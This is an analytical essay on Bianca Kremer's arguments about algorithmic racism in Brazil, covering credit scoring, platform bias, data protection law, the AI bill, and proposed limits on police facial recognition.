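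One of Kremer's statistics supports the lenders' case more than she acknowledges. She reports that small businesses needed 202 billion reais more credit than they could get, and that Black people own half of these businesses. If the harm is that Black owners can't borrow, data that help more of them qualify are a remedy. Kremer does not show that the new register has lowered their chances of getting credit.

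### Search engines and platforms

Most of Kremer's Brazilian examples involving platforms are complaints that users made in public in 2020. A Black influencer noticed that fewer people were seeing her Instagram posts, began posting photographs of white models instead, and recorded a 6,000% rise in reach. Other users reported similar results. The 6,000% figure comes from one account, and followers may well have looked at the posts because they were curious about the sudden change. Kremer presents a promise by Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, to review the app's algorithm as a response to the affair, but the article she cites for it came out in June, four months before the experiment.

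A complaint about Twitter held up better when tested. The company used machine learning to decide which part of a large photograph to show in the feed, and users found that it kept choosing a white man over his Black colleague. Kremer writes that it chose the white face every time. In 2021 Twitter's own researchers ran a much larger comparison and found a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people, and an 8% difference in favour of women. The users were right that there was a bias, but the few pictures they shared exaggerated it. That is probably a fair way to read the other cases on her list too.

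Google's phone keyboard suggested sexual words after "neguinha", a word for a Black girl or woman that can be affectionate or insulting depending on who says it. Google removed the suggestions within days of the complaint and blamed the complexity of human language. A keyboard that learns from what people type will pick up how they talk about Black women, so imitation seems more relevant here than the denial that Lélia Gonzalez described.

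Kremer also draws on Fernanda Carrera's research on image banks, which is more systematic than any of these complaints. According to Yamaguti and Kominek's summary, Carrera searched Getty Images and Shutterstock for "beauty" and got mostly white women. A search for "ugliness" returned a wider range of people, but the white people were making faces or wearing unfashionable accessories, while the Black people were doing neither.

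Kremer argues that money determines who becomes visible on digital platforms. She told Ricci and Torres that advertising is the platforms' central purpose, and that they exclude people whose bodies do not bring in much revenue. An obvious problem with this explanation is that most Brazilians are Black, so an advertiser who ignores them ignores most of the customers. Kremer herself writes in her thesis that the modern economy profits from Black people's buying power.

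The two claims are compatible. A platform may want Black users as an audience and still show them mainly white faces, if users of all colours click on those faces more often and the algorithm learns to show whatever gets clicks. This could happen even if nobody at the company preferred white people. But this explanation is a guess, and Kremer gives no figures on clicks. A researcher could test it by showing randomly chosen users posts that are identical except for having Black or white models, and recording both reach and advertising income.

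Kremer's clearest example of a link between race and revenue is ride-hailing fares. Researchers at George Washington University found that Uber and Lyft charged more in American neighbourhoods with more non-white residents. The companies earn more from the higher fares, so they have less reason to look for the problem. A shortage of drivers in those neighbourhoods could also have raised fares, but Kremer does not discuss whether it did.

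### Work and the economic-loss project

Kremer's thesis touches on automated hiring only while discussing credit. She cites Cathy O'Neil's warning that nearly half of American employers screen applicants by their credit reports. People with bad credit then struggle to find work, and their credit gets worse. Kremer notes that Brazil treats this practice as discriminatory, and refers to a 1995 law against discrimination in employment. Brazilian law therefore already addresses the danger, at least on paper.

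Kremer is more pointed about platform work but offers less evidence. She asks what colour most iFood, Rappi and Uber Eats couriers are, compared with the companies' senior executives, and adds that the answer is on Google. The contrast may be as stark as she implies, but it would also hold across the Brazilian labour market as a whole. Blaming an algorithm would require evidence that the apps give Black couriers fewer or worse-paid jobs than white couriers who work the same hours in the same places.

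Her D4BL project on economic losses could fill that gap, because it focuses particularly on platform labour. Kremer suggests that machine learning helps to exclude Black people from decisions across the economy, and that this lowers the country's productivity and slows its technological development. The project is meant to collect social and economic data and develop indicators of the loss. D4BL's profile gives no estimate, and for now the idea is best treated as a hypothesis.

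It will be hard to test whether racism in new technology contributes to underdevelopment. The profile mentions finding a correlation between the two, but this could arise because poor countries buy worse software, in which case underdevelopment would be causing the racism. Kremer would also have to separate losses to Black workers from losses to Brazil. If an app passes over a Black courier for an equally good white one, the Black courier loses a day's pay but the national economy loses nothing. If a bank refuses a sound business because of its postcode, and nobody else lends to it, both the owner and the country lose.

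## The legal remedies Kremer proposes and the objections to them

Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, already gives some protection to people who suspect that software has discriminated against them. It classes racial or ethnic origin as sensitive data, which organisations may process on fewer grounds than ordinary data. It forbids processing for "unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes". Article 20 lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, including credit decisions, and request clear information about the criteria used.

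The 2018 text required a human to do the review. President Michel Temer removed those words that December. Congress restored a version of them in 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, and Congress let the veto stand. A company can therefore answer a request for review by running its program again.

The LGPD leaves out public security and criminal investigation. It requires a separate law for them, which must allow only what is strictly necessary and respect due process. A man the police stop because of a false match can sue the state but cannot use Article 20.

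### One refused applicant

In the earlier lending example, the lender refused a Black woman from district A who would have repaid. She might first accuse the lender of using her race, although it never recorded it. The LGPD extends its stricter rules for sensitive data to ordinary data that reveal sensitive data and may cause harm, so she could argue that her postcode revealed her race. The lender would reply that it never tried to guess applicants' race, and that a guess based on the postcode would be wrong for one applicant in five.

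She could also rely on the ban on discriminatory purposes. But the lender's purpose was to avoid defaults, and past borrowers in her district had defaulted more often. A judge might read "abusive" broadly enough to cover unfair effects, though the wording gives the lender a reasonable defence.

If the loan applicant asks for a review, the same formula can produce the same refusal. If an employee signed off on the decision, the lender may say it wasn't solely automated, so she has no right to a review. She can ask for the criteria and may learn that her address counted against her, but the lender can withhold the details as a trade secret. If it does, the data protection authority, ANPD, may audit the system for discrimination.

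An audit is probably her best chance, but it needs a count of the lender's decisions by race, which nobody has made. The LGPD's limits on sensitive data protect Black applicants from misuse of such information and also make the count harder. Lenders can process ordinary data to protect credit, but for sensitive data such as race they would need the applicants' consent or some other legal ground.

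Kremer repeats an estimate that Brazilian financial institutions refuse Black people credit three times as often as white people. The estimate would be useful background in a lawsuit against a lender, but the judge would want evidence about that particular lender.

If the applicant got the figures anyway, she could rely on an Inter-American convention against racism, which Brazil brought into force in 2022 and which has constitutional rank there. It recognises indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion puts a racial group at a particular disadvantage without a reasonable and legitimate justification. This fits her case much better than the LGPD does. She could point out that most of the people the lender refused would have repaid, and that the lender could have asked them for better information. She could well win, but her claim would probably stall long before that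 because she wouldn't have the figures.

### Kremer's practical proposals

In her thesis, Kremer uses credit scores to argue for more transparency. She cites the jurist Laura Schertel, who argues that a scoring system is legitimate only if it rests on a recognised statistical method that others can verify. The lawyer Rafael Zanatta adds that people should know which databases went into their score and which factors weighed most.

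One of Kremer's examples is Mosaic, a product of the credit bureau Serasa Experian that sorts Brazilians into 11 groups and 40 segments. An earlier version had groups called "young periphery" and "ageing in the periphery", where "periphery" means the poor outskirts of cities. Serasa offers Mosaic for marketing, and Kremer concedes that outsiders don't know whether credit bureaus' criteria are abusive.

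An applicant would learn from explanations of this kind that her postcode mattered, but she would not see the racial pattern. Showing that pattern would require lenders to report refusals by race to a regulator. Lenders can fairly object to publishing a whole formula, because applicants could game it, but that objection does not apply to refusal rates.

Kremer told Ricci and Torres in 2022 that there was very little transparency about what police databases contain. She said no law expressly allowed public bodies to use facial recognition, and that security would need its own rules. She pointed to the "Penal LGPD", a draft law on police use of data, which a commission of jurists had submitted to the Chamber of Deputies in 2020. It would forbid police from continuously identifying unspecified people in real time unless this was connected to an individual criminal case and authorised by law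 and by a court.

Rules on databases could also require wanted lists to be kept up to date, which might have spared the woman police stopped in Copacabana.

Kremer has also written with Caitlin Mulholland, a civil-law scholar at PUC-Rio, about civil liability for unequal treatment of personal data. Under the LGPD, a company that processes data unlawfully must pay for the harm it causes. A judge can shift the burden of proof to the company if the claim is plausible and the victim would struggle to get the evidence. Shifting the burden might help the applicant more than an explanation would. A lender that had never counted its refusals by race would find it hard to show that it treated people equally, so it would have a reason to start counting. Damages for one lost loan may not justify a lawsuit, but the law also allows collective claims.

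Her other practical proposal concerns who takes part in internet governance. She complained to Ricci and Torres that the Internet Steering Committee consisted mostly of white men over 50, and that its three women, all white, were silenced in meetings. She wanted the debate to start from the needs of riverside, Black, Indigenous and quilombola communities, which have the worst internet access. (Quilombolas are descendants of communities founded by people who escaped slavery.) She has since held a seat on the committee. In her thesis, she had already warned that diversity initiatives are not enough while the same people hold power.

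### Rebuilding legal concepts from Amefricanity

Kremer thinks these measures will disappoint if lawyers keep their current idea of whom the law is for. Her deeper proposal is to rebuild that idea from Gonzalez's concept of Amefricanity, starting with Black and Indigenous experience.

Kremer starts with a Portuguese code of 1603, which supplied much of Brazil's civil law until the country's first Civil Code took effect in 1917. Slavery was legal for most of that time, and the law treated enslaved people as property. She argues that jurists designed private autonomy for property owners, mainly as a power to pass on what they owned, and that the property owner is still the model for the supposedly universal legal subject.

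Her best example is marriage law. In the twentieth century Brazil gave wives more control over their work, property and children. Kremer says this mainly helped white women, because they were the ones who married. Partners in informal unions inherited on different terms from spouses until the Supreme Court equalised the rules in 2017. None of these rules mentioned race. She gives no marriage rates by race, so the size of the effect is unclear, but the example suggests that a lawyer who started with Black women heading households might have dealt with informal unions much earlier.

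Kremer wants to move from autonomy to "self-inscription", a concept she takes from the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe. It means that Black people define themselves without accepting their oppressors' descriptions or a single fixed identity. She also wants lawyers to work in *pretuguês*, Gonzalez's name for the African-influenced language Brazilians speak, a pun on *preto* (black) and *português*. This is a political stance about whose experience legal language should express, and Kremer says she is not trying to add a new category to private law.

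Kremer calls her proposal for technology "racial recentring". She accepts the usual tools of algorithmic governance (accountability, transparency and technical safeguards) but wants race to be central to how people use them. Government, companies and professional bodies would hold hearings and commission surveys and reports in which Black people described their own experience of these systems. She suggests Brazil's national AI strategy as one place to do this. She also draws ideas about solidarity and dignity from Palmares, a free community built in colonial Brazil by people who had escaped slavery.

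A hearing on credit might therefore begin with the residents of district A, who could ask why the lender considers addresses at all, a question that an engineer trying to improve the formula might never ask.

But a judge also needs to know how large a racial gap is unlawful and what would justify it, and the thesis does not supply a test. It also does not explain who would speak for Black Brazilians, who are more than half the population and disagree among themselves. Some may want police cameras because they live with a lot of crime. Mbembe recognises this problem when he warns against a fixed identity, but he doesn't offer a way to settle such disagreements at a hearing. Looking only at race would also miss some of the harm in district A, where the lender refused 100 white applicants under the same rule.

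### Asking for new law while calling legal protection illusory

Kremer calls the protection that Brazilian law gives Black people "illusory" and rejects "controlled inclusion" in the existing idea of a legal subject. She notes that only 244 cases of racism or racial insult reached a conclusion in the state of Rio de Janeiro in about thirty years. Courts rejected 40% of them and acquitted the defendants in 24%. The total is strikingly small for such a large state, but the rejections show little without information on how strong the cases were.

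In interviews, though, Kremer asks for new legislation. To address this tension, she draws on the jurist Silvio Almeida, who sees law as both the most effective way to fight racism and part of the structure that reproduces it. She calls law a field of struggle. Her position is consistent, just as a trade unionist can think the courts favour employers and still take an employer to court.

Kremer has reason to expect little from the laws she asks for, because the same courts would interpret them. Her marriage example suggests, more precisely, that reforms do change lives, but mostly those of people already close to the standard the drafters had in mind. The ANPD could test this by recording the race and income of people who ask for reviews. If poor Black applicants used the right to review and succeeded as often as well-off white applicants, it would be an overstatement to call that right "illusory".

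### Whether existing law is enough

A lawyer who opposed new legislation could argue that the refused applicant already has plenty of rights. Besides the LGPD and the convention, Brazil has a consumer code that lets judges shift the burden of proof. In 2014 the Superior Court of Justice held that credit scoring was lawful, but that consumers could ask which personal information counted and where it came from. On this view, Brazil needs better enforcement, and another statute would mostly add costs.

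Brasil de Fato reported that the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta resisted the proposed AI law before the Senate voted on it. Their opposition to that bill does not mean they think existing law is enough.

The applicant's case suggests this view is about half right. Brazil prohibits indirect discrimination but has no general requirement that lenders produce the figures that would show it. A narrower bill on AI and consumers could help. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that a congressional committee approved a version in June that would restore human review of automated decisions and require audits against algorithmic discrimination. Those audits would still need data on race.

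### Brazil's AI bill and regulation by risk

The main proposal is Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024. It bans uses that carry "excessive" risk, puts extra duties on high-risk systems and imposes few duties on most others. In a technical note from early 2026, CGI.br defends this approach because the duties increase with the risk, so small firms and low-risk programs avoid most of them. A regulator could also add uses to the high-risk list as technology changes.

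The bill expressly covers indirect discrimination, which CGI.br considers fundamental because AI systems can have unforeseen effects. High-risk systems would need an algorithmic impact assessment. Brasil de Fato (2024) gave entrance exams, health, education and policing as examples of high-risk areas, but not credit. Someone refused credit might therefore depend on the regulator to add it to the high-risk list.

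She would also depend on the lender, because Article 12 says that a company *may* assess its system's risk before using it, even though the company's other duties depend on the result. CGI.br calls this contradictory and wants the assessment to be compulsory, with a simpler version for small firms.

Even a compulsory assessment would leave much of the first judgement to the company, and Kremer's thesis gives a reason to worry about that. She cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics with three other ethicists and 48 people from other fields, including many from industry. He called the result "ethics washing", in which companies promote debates about ethics to delay effective rules. Impact assessments could also be used to delay rules if no one outside the company checks them.

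In her thesis, Kremer also warns against adopting foreign frameworks uncritically, and the bill's risk categories resemble those of the European Union. But she wrote the thesis two years before the bill existed and does not appear to have published an opinion on the bill. CGI.br's note gives the committee's position, which may differ from hers.

The bill had not become law by mid-2026. According to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, the president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, said on 9 June that the Chamber's text was unfinished and needed agreement with the Senate first. The Chamber then postponed its vote until after the October elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July. It is unclear whether the Chamber has voted since.

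### Banning police facial recognition

The Senate's text bans remote biometric identification in real time in public places, but with four exceptions:

- criminal investigations, if a judge authorises it, there are reasonable signs of guilt and no other means of proof will do;
- searches for victims and missing people, or cases of serious and imminent danger to life;
- crimes in progress that carry more than two years in prison;
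- recapturing fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants or other court restrictions.

These exceptions cover much of what the police want the cameras for. The stop in Copacabana would probably fall under the last one. CGI.br argues that a camera can't find one wanted person without scanning everyone who passes, so police would have to leave the system running all the time. It also notes that the excepted uses are not expressly on the high-risk list and might not be subject to the duties that apply to listed uses.

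CGI.br cites a December 2025 count of 495 active projects, which could put about 87 million Brazilians under surveillance. It also describes a system that Buenos Aires set up to find about 40,000 fugitives, and that officials used to obtain personal information on about 10 million people.

Campaigners using the slogan "Tire meu rosto da sua mira" ("Take my face out of your sights") want a complete ban on police use of facial recognition. CGI.br proposes a rule that is stricter than the Senate's but short of a complete ban. It would delete all four exceptions but let a regulator create narrow ones after public consultation, with human review and a record that others can audit.

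Police argue that the cameras help them catch people wanted on court warrants. During Rio's carnival in 2019, the system led to eight such arrests in ten days, and the state governor called it a success. A ban would give up arrests made this way. To judge whether these arrests justify the cameras, the public would need to know the system's cost, the number of false alarms and how many of the eight people the police would have found anyway.

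Predicting who will commit a crime raises a similar dispute. The Senate's text bans systems that use people's traits or past behaviour to assess their risk of offending, which seems to rule out a score like COMPAS. But it also lists profiling to predict offences as a high-risk use, which implies the police may do it. CGI.br wants to remove that entry, arguing that such predictions violate the presumption of innocence and that technical improvements can't fix this.

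Kremer was more cautious about bans in 2022. In an interview with Ricci and Torres, she said she objected to the misuse of facial recognition, not to the technology itself. When they later asked about a São Paulo state bill to stop public authorities from using it, she said it was hard to see such bills achieving much, because mass surveillance encouraged a police-minded political climate that put itself above fundamental rights.

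So Kremer could still agree with the campaigners, who object to police use of facial recognition and not to people unlocking their phones with their faces. She could regard all police use as misuse and still doubt that legislators would ban it. But her pessimism applies equally to the regulation she prefers, since the Penal LGPD needs politicians' votes in the same political climate. In early 2026, more than five years after the jurists delivered their draft, CGI.br was still asking for a specific law on police use of personal data.
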